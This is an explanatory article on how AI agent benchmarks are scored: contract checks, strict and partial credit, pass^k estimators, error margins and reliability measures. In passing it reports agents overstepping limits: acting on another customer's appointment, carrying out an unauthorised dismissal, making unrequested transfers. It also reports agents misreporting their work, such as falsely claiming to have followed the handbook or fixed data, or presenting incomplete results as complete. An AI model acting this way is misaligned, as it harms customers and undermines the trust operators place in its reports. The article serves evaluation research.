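| Order | 164 | Validate before transferring |
| Response | 402 | Not used |
| Target state | 180 | Final balances of $130.00 and $2,500.75 |
| Protected state | 45 | Not used |
| Forbidden calls or arguments | 136 | Never attempt to transfer the $1,000 |

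A response check sends the agent's messages to the judge. A protected-state check confirms that the agent has not changed a particular record, such as another customer's account. The order check usually allows other calls between the required ones, so an extra lookup does not cause a failure.

Each check c gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the verdict is their product:

Y = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

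One failed check therefore makes the result 0. Thinkingbox combines its checks in the same way.

The checks on calls can catch misconduct that leaves the records unchanged. In one task, a customer asks to move an appointment that belongs to someone else and claims to have permission. Of 16 models, 13 tried to remove the appointment from the schedule. The tool rejected every attempt, so a comparison of the records would have found nothing wrong. All 13 models failed the contract for trying, although the judge accepted 12 of their replies. The standard is strict, since the tool's safeguard worked, but it identifies agents that depend on that safeguard.

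Across the 16 models, the judge accepted the replies in 5,592 runs, but 650 of those runs failed another check in their contracts. A grader that used only the judge would have passed 44% of the failed runs on tasks with a response check. In Thinkingbox-bench, a grader that required a clean ending and a state-changing call would have counted far more of the failures, 81%, as complete. The two benchmarks define failure differently, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much reading the replies helps.

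Some of the 650 failures may be due more to the contract than to the agent. In one run from a separate set of tests, GPT-5.5 called the right tool to check whether products worked together, but it searched for compatible products when the contract required a search for incompatible ones. The judge accepted its reply, but the run failed because of that one argument. If the search also gave the customer a correct answer, the contract rejected a valid approach, which Thinkingbox aimed to avoid.

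Although CRM-Agent-Bench uses a stateful environment, the comparison of records rarely determines whether a run passes. Six models failed a total of 592 runs. The only check to fail was the response check in 110 of those runs, a single check on actions, arguments or order in 126, and a target-state check in one. This is partly because only 200 of the 555 tasks check any records, and partly because an agent that makes the required calls correctly will usually leave the right records too.

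Where a contract does check the records, it checks only the fields listed in it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this limit by adding an unrequested $1 transfer to a correct checkout. The run still passed because the contract did not list the two account balances. A comparison of the whole database, as in Thinkingbox, would have caught the transfer.

They also ran a blind audit of 16 runs, chosen by hand, in which the auditor saw every tool call but not the contract or its verdict. The auditor agreed with the contract's verdict on 14 runs and disagreed on two that it had passed. One was the run with the extra $1 transfer, and the other was a checkout with three $55 payments, the last made after the customer had asked only for a receipt.

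### When there is no database to compare

Comparing records normally requires a working database and tools, which take a lot of work to build. AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026). Their team at PayPal proposes keeping the comparison but having a language model infer the records.

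Each task specifies the customer's goal, the starting facts, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. Language models simulate the customer and the tools. After each tool call, a model called the state tracker reads the run so far and writes out what the records should now contain. For example, if the agent adds $100 to a customer's balance and the tool reports success, the tracker raises the balance by $100, while a product search leaves the records unchanged. The tracker rereads the whole run each time instead of updating its previous answer, because mistakes could otherwise build up.

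At the end of the run, an LLM judge compares the inferred state and the conversation against the expected outcome. It decides whether the agent met the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault. A golden-state comparison alone can't determine which of them was at fault.

Chuang and colleagues report that human experts agreed with their judges more than 90% of the time. A separate judge found that the simulated tools invented information in 1.33% of runs and the simulated customer did so in 0.67%. These low rates depended on detailed task descriptions. The simulators invented more information when the team randomly removed some of the starting facts.

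The inferred records are still weaker evidence than a real database. The tracker records only what the simulated tools report, so if a tool wrongly reports a success, there is no independent record to check it against. By default, the same model simulates the customer and the tools, tracks the state and judges the result, so one misunderstanding could affect every stage. Disagreement between the judge and human experts on even a few percent of runs also matters when scores are close. GPT-5 scored 85.76% at one reasoning-effort setting and 80.53% at another, and grading errors could account for some of that gap if they affected the two settings differently.

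## Why a run must meet every criterion to pass

Suppose the rubric for Marta Lind's return has ten criteria, and an agent meets nine of them. Each criterion scores 1 if met and 0 if not. For m criteria with scores c₁ to cₘ, the strict verdict Y is the product of the scores, and partial credit P is their average. This run gets 0 for Y and 0.9 for P. Over many runs, the average of Y is the strict pass rate, and the average of P is the average share of criteria met.

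### One score for training and another for reporting

For Corecraft, Mehta and colleagues used P as the training reward and the strict pass rate as the published score.

Training needs a score that separates better attempts from worse ones. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each task 16 times, then adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward were Y and all 16 attempts failed, every attempt would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. This would happen often on hard tasks, since a model that passes a task 5% of the time fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time. Partial credit still separates an attempt that met eight criteria from one that met three when both fail.

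The drawback of partial credit is that a model can always skip one difficult criterion out of ten and still earn a reward of 0.9. In Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues use the strict verdict as the reward, although the software can also supply each check's result separately. Their reward gives no credit for an incomplete job, but the model can learn from it only on tasks that it sometimes passes.

A company considering an agent wants to know how often it will finish a job without someone having to correct it. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test of office work in banking, consulting and law, uses the strict pass rate for this reason. This is the probability that an agent meets every criterion in one attempt at a randomly chosen task. An average of 90% of criteria met doesn't show this, because it could mean nine perfect runs and one complete failure, or ten runs that each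 miss one criterion in ten.

### The argument for strict grading

The usual argument for strictness is that support work is useful only when it is complete. This is true of Marta's return. If the agent identifies her, finds the order, checks the policy and gets her agreement, but never files the return, she still has no refund.

Other work is easier to divide. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by long company handbooks. In one task, the agent must schedule exit interviews for three employees leaving a university. If it booked only two correctly, it would fail, but a colleague would have just one left to book. The colleague would first have to notice the gap, though, and the agent might not mention it. Nearly every failed run that Panavas and colleagues read ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. Partly finished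 work therefore saves less time than the share of criteria met would suggest.

Another argument for requiring every criterion is that one serious error can outweigh everything the agent did right. In another handbook task, only two named people may authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who is neither of them orders one by email. In every run the team examined, GPT-5.5 went ahead. It revoked the employee's access, requested the final pay and announced the departure to colleagues. How well it carried out those steps makes little difference, because the dismissal was unauthorised.

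Many errors are minor, but a rubric that counts all criteria equally doesn't distinguish them from serious ones. Suppose two agents handle Marta's return correctly, but one writes the date in the wrong format and the other tells her a different customer's home address. Each has missed one criterion out of ten, so both get 90% in partial credit and fail under strict grading. Failing the whole run is justified for the privacy breach but not for the date. A formatting error can still matter if someone else depends on the format, as when an insurer requires a particular subject line.

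In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had taken a $40 card payment and a $60 PayPal payment, sent both receipts and awarded the correct 1,000 loyalty points, but had not made the two required audit log entries. The customer had everything she needed, and an employee could have added the entries later, but a company that must account for every payment might reasonably consider the job unfinished.

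Supporters of strict grading also object that averaging gives agents credit for meeting easy criteria, especially those that forbid something. In the exit-interview task, the agent must leave the mailbox, the ticket board and the employees' records unchanged. An agent that did nothing would meet these requirements and get partial credit.

In 165 of CRM-Agent-Bench's tasks, the contract prohibits a particular call, argument or change to a record. Across 16 models, 91.2% of the runs on these tasks broke no prohibition, but only 66.8% passed the full contract. Nemotron Super 3 120B avoided prohibited actions in 95.2% of runs, the highest rate of any model, but ranked 14th overall. It also made the fewest tool calls per task, which may partly explain why it broke so few prohibitions.

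The objection is weaker when the rubric contains no easy criteria. Vidgen and colleagues included only criteria that a task must meet to be complete, about four per task on average, so partial credit in their test reflects progress on essential parts of the task. They still use the strict rate as their main score because missing any one criterion leaves the task incomplete.

### How small errors add up

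If an agent meets each criterion with probability p, and the criteria are independent of one another, it meets all m of them with probability pᵐ:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | 4 criteria | 10 criteria | 20 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

So an agent that meets 95% of the criteria would pass only 36% of tasks with twenty criteria. If it improved to 99%, it would pass 82% of them. Under strict grading, a fairly small gain in accuracy can look like a sudden, large gain in ability.

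Real criteria are seldom independent. An agent that opens the wrong order will probably miss several criteria at once, and some tasks are harder than others in every respect. In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on average. If the criteria had been independent, it would have passed only about 2% of tasks with four criteria, but its overall strict pass rate was 24.0%. Tasks with only one or two criteria account for part of the difference. The rest is probably because the agent got some tasks entirely right and others almost entirely wrong.

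Without the assumption of independence, the strict pass rate sets only loose limits on the average. Suppose an agent passes 30% of its runs on tasks with ten criteria. If it met no criteria in the failed runs, the average share met would be 30%. If it missed exactly one criterion in every failed run, the average would be 30% + 70% × 0.9 = 93%. In general, if S is the strict pass rate and A is the average share of criteria met,

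S ≤ A ≤ 1 − (1 − S)/m

Because a run must meet every criterion to pass, Corecraft's top score of 30.80% could come from an agent that meets nearly all the criteria on the tasks it fails, or from one that meets very few. Mehta and colleagues' comparison of leading models lists only strict pass rates, so it can't show which is closer to the truth.

When a paper gives both scores, a reader can work out how close the failures came. Every passing run meets all its criteria, so the average share met in the failed runs is

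F = (A − S)/(1 − S)

In APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a strict pass rate of 24.0% and an average score of 39.5%, so its failed runs met an average of (39.5 − 24.0)/(100 − 24.0), or about 20%, of the criteria. GPT-5.2 had a strict pass rate of 23.0% and an average score of 38.7%, which also gives about 20%. The gap of about 15 points between the two scores is therefore not evidence of many near misses.

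In other tests, failed runs came much closer to passing. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which tests agents on research work, reports that failed runs passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average. Scores with partial credit were 21.7 to 35.9 points higher than all-or-nothing scores.

Panavas and colleagues counted how many runs would pass if they could miss one criterion. The pass rate rose from 21.9% to about 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, and from 21.5% to about 32% for GPT-5.5. About three in ten of Opus's failed runs missed only one criterion, compared with about one in eight of GPT-5.5's. The researchers add that the missed criterion was often an important safeguard, such as an approval, so a near miss could still be a serious failure.

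### How a judge's mistakes add up

Strict grading also magnifies grading errors. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent. With ten criteria, the judge accepts all of them in a perfect run with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of perfect runs fail. With twenty criteria, about 33% fail. In both cases, the average partial-credit score for a perfect run falls by only two percentage points.

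Error rates of about 2% are realistic. Vidgen and colleagues found that their judge rejected 4 of 212 criteria that human experts considered met, or 1.9%. With four criteria per task, the judge would fail about 7% of perfect runs. In *APEX-Accounting*, a test of bookkeeping and accounting work, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) found that their judge rejected 21 of 820 met criteria, or 2.6%. The median task there has ten criteria, so an agent that never made a mistake would pass such a task only about 77% of the time under strict grading.

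The judge also errs in the agent's favour, accepting 28 of the 867 criteria that the experts considered unmet. These errors affect the strict score less, because a run that misses several criteria passes only if the judge wrongly accepts all of them. Even a run that misses only one of ten criteria would pass less than 3% of the time.

These calculations assume that a judge's errors are spread evenly across criteria. If a few badly worded criteria cause most of the errors, the judge will fail almost every perfect run on a handful of tasks and few on the rest.

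The problem also depends on how many verdicts the judge gives. Panavas and colleagues check all 824 criteria with a program instead of an LLM judge. In CRM-Agent-Bench, the judge checks 465 criteria across 402 tasks, so in most of those tasks it has only one chance to reject a good reply.

Human graders would not remove the problem either. In *sudo L7*, a test of whether coding agents show the judgement of senior engineers, Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) had two engineers grade the same attempts separately. They agreed on 85% of the verdicts on individual criteria. Each task has about six criteria that can fail an attempt. If disagreements were independent, the two engineers would agree on all six only 38% of the time. They would agree more often on whether the attempt passed, since both can fail an attempt while disagreeing about which criteria it missed.

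### Other ways to score a run

The simplest remedy is to publish both the average and the strict score, as Vidgen and colleagues do. This takes almost no extra work, because the graders have already produced the verdicts. Benchek and colleagues use the average as their main score because it distinguishes a model that completes most of a task from one that fails outright. Their results also show why the strict score is still necessary. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, with 56.4% of criteria met, but it met every criterion in at least one of eight attempts on only 20.1% of the tasks.

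A published score also needs to be labeled as a strict rate or an average. On its *APEX Benchmarks* page, Mercor lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on a revised version of APEX-Agents but doesn't state which this is. For the leader in the original paper, the two numbers were 15.5 points apart.

Another approach is to pass any run above a set threshold. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which covers everyday digital work, a run passes if it scores at least 85% overall and no part of its rubric scores below 3. The share of all runs that pass would fall from 53.86% with a threshold of 75% to 31.72% at 85% and 7.38% at 95%. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects any claim about how many tasks agents can do, but it hardly changes their ranking between 75% and 90%. Surge AI sets a 95% threshold in a test of tax work called DAYJOB: Tax, and the best model passes 10.8% of attempts.

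A threshold also does nothing to separate serious errors from trivial ones. Weights can help with this. If wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, the weighted score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria:

P_w = (w₁c₁ + … + wₘcₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

A tester could give the privacy criterion in Marta's task a weight of 10 and the other nine criteria a weight of 1 each. The agent with the wrong date format would then score 18/19, or 95%, and the agent that revealed an address would score 9/19, or 47%. The second agent would still get nearly half marks for a run that the company would probably report as a data breach.

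Heiner and colleagues let only critical criteria fail an attempt. Each task's writers assign its criteria to levels of severity, and the two highest levels, which contain 374 of the 1,287 criteria, count as critical. Missing any other criterion only lowers a separate, weighted score. The grader isn't given the severity levels, so they can't affect its verdicts, and the team can rescore old attempts under another rule without grading them again.

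The rules give different results for the two agents in Marta's case:

| Scoring rule | Wrong date format | Another customer's address revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Fail | Fail |
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted average | 95% | 47% |
| Pass at 85% of criteria | Pass | Pass |
| Pass if all critical criteria are met | Pass | Fail |

Only the last rule gives the verdicts that most support managers would probably want. It also reduces the effect of long rubrics. The median sudo L7 task has 22 criteria. An agent that met each criterion independently 95% of the time would meet all 22 in 32% of attempts, but would meet six critical ones in 74%.

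But the people who write the criteria have to decide in advance what is critical, and others can disagree with them. In one sudo L7 task, an agent has to make the fraud labels in a dataset trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" while known problems remained. A user who would rely on that sentence might agree with the failing grade, while one who planned to check the data anyway might have preferred Opus's work.

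*ShellBench* (2026), another test of everyday tasks, also fails a run that misses any criterion, but it labels each criterion as correctness or safety. This lets researchers count agents that did the work wrongly separately from those that took a harmful or prohibited step.

### Strict tests with high pass rates

Strict grading does not by itself produce low scores. In CRM-Agent-Bench, where a run must pass every check in its contract, the 16 systems passed between 64.32% and 83.60% of the 555 tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first with 464 passes and Claude Opus 5 had 459, a difference that could be due to chance. The top eight systems were within three percentage points of one another.

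On the 402 tasks with a judged reply, adding the checks on calls and records lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 92.3% to 81.8%. GPT-4.1 Nano, one of the two weakest systems, fell from 80.1% to 65.4%.

The scores are probably high partly because the contracts are short. On average, a task uses between three and four of the seven kinds of check, whereas a task in HANDBOOK.md has 12.7 criteria, and the best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of runs. Task selection also matters. Heiner and colleagues started every sudo L7 task from a point where a leading model had failed, and their best pass rate is 52.2%. Banerjee and colleagues adapted their tasks from existing customer-management applications and a public collection of example agents, which would include much more routine work.

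On average, the 16 systems did worst in customer support, the domain closest to Marta's case. They passed 56.35% of its tasks, compared with 77.15% in travel, the next hardest domain, and 90.24% in customer and employee onboarding. Every system did worse in customer support than on the benchmark as a whole. The best result in customer support was 68.00%, from Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked 12th overall.

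## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The scores so far describe single runs. An agent that passes Marta Lind's task on one run may fail it on the next, because its own wording and the simulated customer's are both partly random. A pass rate of 50% could therefore mean that an agent passes half the tasks every time, or that it passes every task half the time.

### Three measures

Suppose an agent passes a particular task with probability ρ, and its runs are independent of one another. Researchers calculate three measures for each task and then average them over all the tasks:

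| Measure | Value for one task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | ρ | How often does a single run pass? |
| pass@k | 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ | How likely is at least one pass in k runs? |
| pass^k | ρᵏ | How likely are k passes in k runs? |

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for a customer who contacts the shop once, but a company that wants to handle the same request correctly all k times it comes in cares about pass^k.

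Pass@k is useful when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one. Yao and colleagues give the example of programming, where automatic tests can pick out a working solution. This seldom works in customer support. If the agent sends Marta's refund to the wrong card on its first attempt, a correct second attempt doesn't recover the money.

Two imaginary agents show how far the measures can diverge:

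| | Always passes half the tasks, never the rest | Passes every task half the time |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@20 | 50% | 99.9999% |
| pass^20 | 50% | 0.0001%, or about one in a million |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that applying these formulas to an overall pass rate generally gives a different answer from applying them to each task and then averaging. For example, Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.5% on Thinkingbox-bench. If every task were equally hard for it, its probability of passing a task 20 times in a row would be 0.665²⁰, or 0.03%. It actually passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, because some tasks are easy for it and others are nearly impossible.

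### Twenty runs of every task

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks, which makes 10,140 runs per model. The table gives the results for six of them:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in some runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
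| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a percentage point apart on pass@1, but like the two imaginary agents, they differ in consistency. Astra gave the same result in all 20 runs on 378 tasks, about three-quarters of the total, while Kimi-K3 did so on only 99. Each model succeeded in roughly half its runs on the tasks it passed only sometimes.

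This difference affects what a low score shows about ability. The tasks that Astra never passed account for about 70% of its failed runs. For Kimi-K3, the figure is 14%, so most of its failures were on tasks that it passed in at least one other run. Its pass rate was only 57%, but it passed 94% of the tasks at least once, so its score mostly reflects inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

A single pass in 20 runs is weak evidence of ability. An agent that guessed whether to grant an insurance customer an extension would sometimes leave the right records. If an agent never passes a task, it may lack the ability, or the task itself may be faulty.

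A company could plan around Astra's results more easily. It could give Astra the kinds of request that Astra always handles correctly and send the rest to employees, if real requests are similar enough to the tested ones for the company to tell which kind each one is. Kimi-K3 can do more kinds of work, but someone would have to check nearly all of it.

Twenty runs are also too few to show that an agent is dependable. An agent that passes a task 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs, but it would still fail about 50 out of 1,000 such requests. Likewise, an agent that passes 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20.

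Some failed runs may have little to do with the model. Li and colleagues count failed connections and other system errors as failures. They audited 9,157 conversations for another purpose, and 63 of them (about 0.7%) ended in technical errors. If such errors occurred at random at that rate, an otherwise perfect agent would fail at least one run on about 13% of tasks, while its pass@1 would fall by less than one percentage point.

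### Two ways to estimate pass^k

Since ρ is unknown, researchers have to estimate pass^k from the number of successes, s, in n runs of a task. There are two common formulas:

- unbiased estimate: C(s, k) / C(n, k)
- plug-in estimate: (s / n)ᵏ

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k runs out of n. The unbiased estimate of pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used when they introduced the measure, is the share of these groups in which every run passed. If an agent passes 18 of 20 runs, 8,568 of the 15,504 possible groups of five contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 55.3%. The plug-in estimate raises the observed pass rate to the power k, which gives 0.9⁵, or 59.0%.

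The plug-in estimate is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu explain that it amounts to drawing k runs from the n observed ones and putting each back before the next draw, so the same success can count more than once. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and a researcher estimates pass^2 from two runs. Both runs pass with probability 25%, and exactly one passes with probability 50%. The unbiased formula gives 1 for two passes and 0 otherwise, so it averages 25%. The plug-in formula also gives ¼ for one pass, so it averages 25% + 50% × ¼ = 37.5%.

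The two formulas can give very different results when k equals the number of runs, as it does for pass^20 in Thinkingbox-bench. The unbiased formula then gives a task 100% if all 20 runs passed and 0% if any failed. The plug-in formula gives 36% for 19 passes and 12% for 18. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing a task on each run, its true pass^20 is about 12%, but the plug-in estimate averages about 26%.

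Li and colleagues chose the plug-in estimate anyway, because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than k successes and so barely distinguishes between models on hard tasks. That aim is reasonable, but the plug-in estimate produces some odd results. They report a pass^20 of 0.72% for Grok-4.3, although it failed every task at least once in 20 runs.

It also means published figures for the same runs can disagree. GPT-5.4 passed 128 of 507 tasks in all 20 runs. Microsoft's article divides those numbers to get a pass^20 of 25.25%, while the paper reports 30.62%. For Kimi-K2.6, an older version of Kimi, the article reports 3.16% and the paper 4.60%.

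The paper's headline figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, appears to follow the unbiased formula, since it equals 241 divided by 507. The plug-in formula would give the same figure only if Opus 5 passed none of its 160 intermediate tasks more than 14 times, which is very unlikely because it passed them about 12 times on average. The other leading models' figures are higher than their task counts divided by 507, so the published percentages understate Opus 5's lead. Opus 5 is less than one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra by the published percentages, 47.53% to 46.89%, but two points ahead by the counts, 241 tasks to 231, which are a fairer comparison.

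### How much a small lead means

Any benchmark contains only some of the tasks that its authors could have written, and a different selection would have given a different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. If an agent attempts M tasks once each and passes a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / M)

For a pass rate of 25% on 150 tasks, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 150), or about 3.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the agent's pass rate on a very large set of similar tasks could plausibly be from 18% to 32%. Another agent that scored 28% might be no better. Comparing two agents task by task on the same test is usually more precise, but that requires the results for each task, which a table of averages doesn't include.

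Running each task many times helps less than one might expect. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

variance = τ² / M + q / (N × M)

N is the number of runs per task. τ² measures how much the agent's chance of passing, ρ, differs from task to task, while q is the average of ρ(1 − ρ) and measures how much its results vary on the same task. Adding tasks reduces the contributions of both τ² and q, but adding runs per task reduces only the contribution of q.

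On 507 tasks, the imaginary agent that always passes the same half has a standard error of 2.2 points whether it attempts each task once or 20 times, because repeated runs give the same results. For the imaginary agent that passes every task half the time, 20 runs reduce the standard error from 2.2 points to 0.5. Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-6 Astra, which passes most tasks either every time or never, has a standard error of 2.03 points, compared with 1.55 for Kimi-K3.

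Treating 20 runs of one task as 20 separate tasks is therefore a mistake. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent with 20 runs on each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as independent tasks gave 2.5 points.

Repeated runs measure very well how an agent performs on these exact tasks, but companies choosing an agent usually want to know how it would handle their own customers' requests. Even the larger standard error may be too small for that purpose, because the formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from those requests. Benchmark tasks often share templates or were selected for difficulty, and more runs cannot correct an unrepresentative selection.

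On Thinkingbox-bench, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.1 points on pass@1, which is well within the margin of error because their standard errors are 1.91 and 1.63 points. Other differences between the two are too large to dismiss as noise. Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 113 more tasks than GPT-5.4 did, while GPT-5.4 passed 68% of runs in the travel domain, compared with 50% for Opus 5.

### Runs missing from the score

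A pass rate also depends on which runs the testers count. Yano and colleagues, who adapted tau-bench into Japanese as J-tau, found that the benchmark's software treats an empty reply or a badly formed tool call as a technical fault. It repeats the run up to three times and leaves it out of the average if the fault persists. They object that these faults are usually the model's own errors, so the procedure inflates the pass rates of models that make them often.

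The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies but still scored 93.3%, the highest of the 11 models compared. When the researchers counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest of the 11. The same change lowered its retail score from 85.3% to 50.9% and its telecom score from 98.7% to 52.0%.

Leaving out the empty runs doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. A score of 93.3% on the remaining 75 airline runs would be 70 passes, or about 47% of all 150. The retries probably explain much of the rest, because they give the model extra chances to finish a run that had gone wrong. This makes the published pass@1 partly a pass@k score.

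Leading models seldom make these errors, and their scores changed little. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 84.5% to 81.3% in retail and rose from 85.3% to 87.3% in airline. Stricter scoring can't raise a score on the same runs, so the rise must come from random variation between two sets of runs. The objection is therefore serious for rankings that include small models, but it gives little reason to doubt the best models' high tau-bench scores.

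Thinkingbox-bench counts every system error as a failure, even when an empty reply is caused by a fault in the company's servers rather than by the model. This is the better choice for estimating how a whole service would perform, because the customer gets no answer either way. For comparing models, reporting the number of such runs separately would be more informative.

### Reliability beyond pass^k

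Pass^k mixes two things, how many tasks an agent can do and how consistently it does them. An agent that always passes the same 20% of tasks has a pass^k of 20% for every k, although its behaviour is perfectly predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure consistency separately from ability. For each task, they take the observed pass rate p and calculate

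consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes exactly half its runs. An agent that passes the same half of the tasks every time would therefore average 1, while one that passes each task in half its runs would have a true consistency of 0.

With few runs, the formula is biased much like the plug-in estimate. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. An agent that passed each run with probability one-half would average 0.2 on this measure, above its true score, because it could never pass exactly half of five runs and would often pass one or four. The bias raises low scores the most, so the true differences in consistency between agents tend to be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

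The researchers also ask questions that repeated runs of an unchanged task can't answer. Their 12 measures cover four aspects of reliability:

- Consistency includes whether an agent takes similar steps in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money, as well as whether it gets the same result.
- Robustness is how well the agent's pass rate holds up when tools fail, when data arrive in a different format, or when someone rewords the request.
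- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results and is higher for runs that passed than for runs that failed.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does.

A company could use an agent that often failed if its failures were predictable. If the agent reported low confidence whenever it had mishandled a return, an employee could review only the low-confidence cases. If an agent with the same pass rate gave no such warning, the employee would have to check every case.

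Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA's 165 research tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and on the 26 tau-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. They found that accuracy had risen substantially in two years but overall reliability had improved only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA.

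Models often failed to repeat a success, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with simulated tool failures, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Models' stated confidence had become noticeably more accurate on average, but on GAIA it had not become better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, and for some recent models it had become worse. Newer models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

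These results cover a narrow range of work. The airline benchmark has only 26 tasks, so the standard error of a 50% pass rate can be nearly 10 points, and modest differences between models could be due to chance. The team also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. They turned off the deliberate randomness in models' output where possible, so those models could be less consistent in normal use.

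Rabanser and colleagues argue that testers can rely on accuracy alone to show that an agent is reliable only when accuracy is nearly perfect. The formulas support this claim. An agent with a pass@1 of 95% must have an average consistency of at least 0.81, but at 65% the minimum is only 0.09. Even at 95%, pass^20 could be anywhere from 36%, if failures are spread evenly across all the tasks, to 95%, if the same few tasks fail every time.

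## What kinds of mistakes the agents make

Suppose an agent sends Marta Lind's refund to the wrong card. It may be unable to match payments to orders, or it may have slipped on something it usually gets right. The task itself could also be faulty. A failed run is good evidence of a capability gap, meaning something the model cannot do reliably, only under three conditions:

- The task is sound. The request, the policy and the records lead to the outcome that the checks require, and the tools can produce it.
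- The agent had a fair chance. It could see the rules, find the facts it needed and take enough steps to finish.
- The same mistake recurs across tasks, so neither chance nor one odd request explains it.

If any model passes a task, the task can be done. In one EnterpriseOps-Gym task, the user wants a folder shared with two outside auditors and two incidents marked as resolved but not closed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved it in 12 tool calls, so a missing tool can't explain another agent's failure. But the checks could still reject some other correct solution.

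ServiceNow, whose researchers built EnterpriseOps-Gym, writes that the results reflect "the floor of what's possible, not the ceiling", because the models work without the guardrails and workflow software that a company could add. ServiceNow sells such software, so it has an interest in this reading. But it is useful to separate a model's mistakes from those of the whole system, and whether the test is fair depends on which of the two it is meant to measure. A model that tries to close an incident too early has a weakness, even if other software would stop it and the company might never notice.

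### Corecraft's failures in February 2026

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate on Corecraft at 30.80%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 29.70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 27.20%. Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3 Max Thinking tied for last at 3.60%. Newer models have since replaced all three leaders.

Mehta and colleagues give three examples of the "genuine capability gaps" they see in the leading models. In one, a customer has a problem with a monitor. GPT-5.2 started by searching the help articles for general advice about monitors and never found the right article. They argue that the model should first have looked up the customer's order to learn which monitor the customer had, and then searched for that product. They add that few runs by any model did this.

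Surge AI's announcement describes a similar failure, possibly on the same task, but the details suggest a different cause. In that run, GPT-5.2 already had the name of the customer's monitor, ClarityOne. It tried nine searches, including "monitor resolution", "4K monitor" and "native resolution", and found nothing, because the tool matches exact strings. Searching for the product name would have found the user guide, but so would searching for just "monitor" or "resolution". The agent's main mistake was never trying a shorter search. Claude Opus 4.6 made the same mistake in six searches about a faulty cooling system.

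In another example from Mehta and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product. It set the search limit itself, received exactly 10 orders going back only to November 18, and reported them as the full list. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model didn't recognise an obvious sign that the results were incomplete.

On the motherboard task described earlier, GPT-5.2 did recognise the search limit. All four of its searches returned 10 orders, and it reasoned that the limit made a total count impossible. It then advised the employee to request a report from the product manager. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the same limit and searched again with earlier dates. GPT-5.2 therefore failed twice because of the limit, once by missing it and once by giving up, and these mistakes would probably need different training to fix.

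In the remaining example, Claude Opus 4.6 priced a custom-built computer by adding up the prices of the parts and never checked whether the shop sold the same configuration ready-made for less. Other runs found the cheaper machine. Mehta and colleagues say a human employee would routinely check both prices, and a customer would prefer that. But if the customer asked only for the price of the build, the sum of the parts is a reasonable answer, so this failure is weaker evidence of a gap than the other two.

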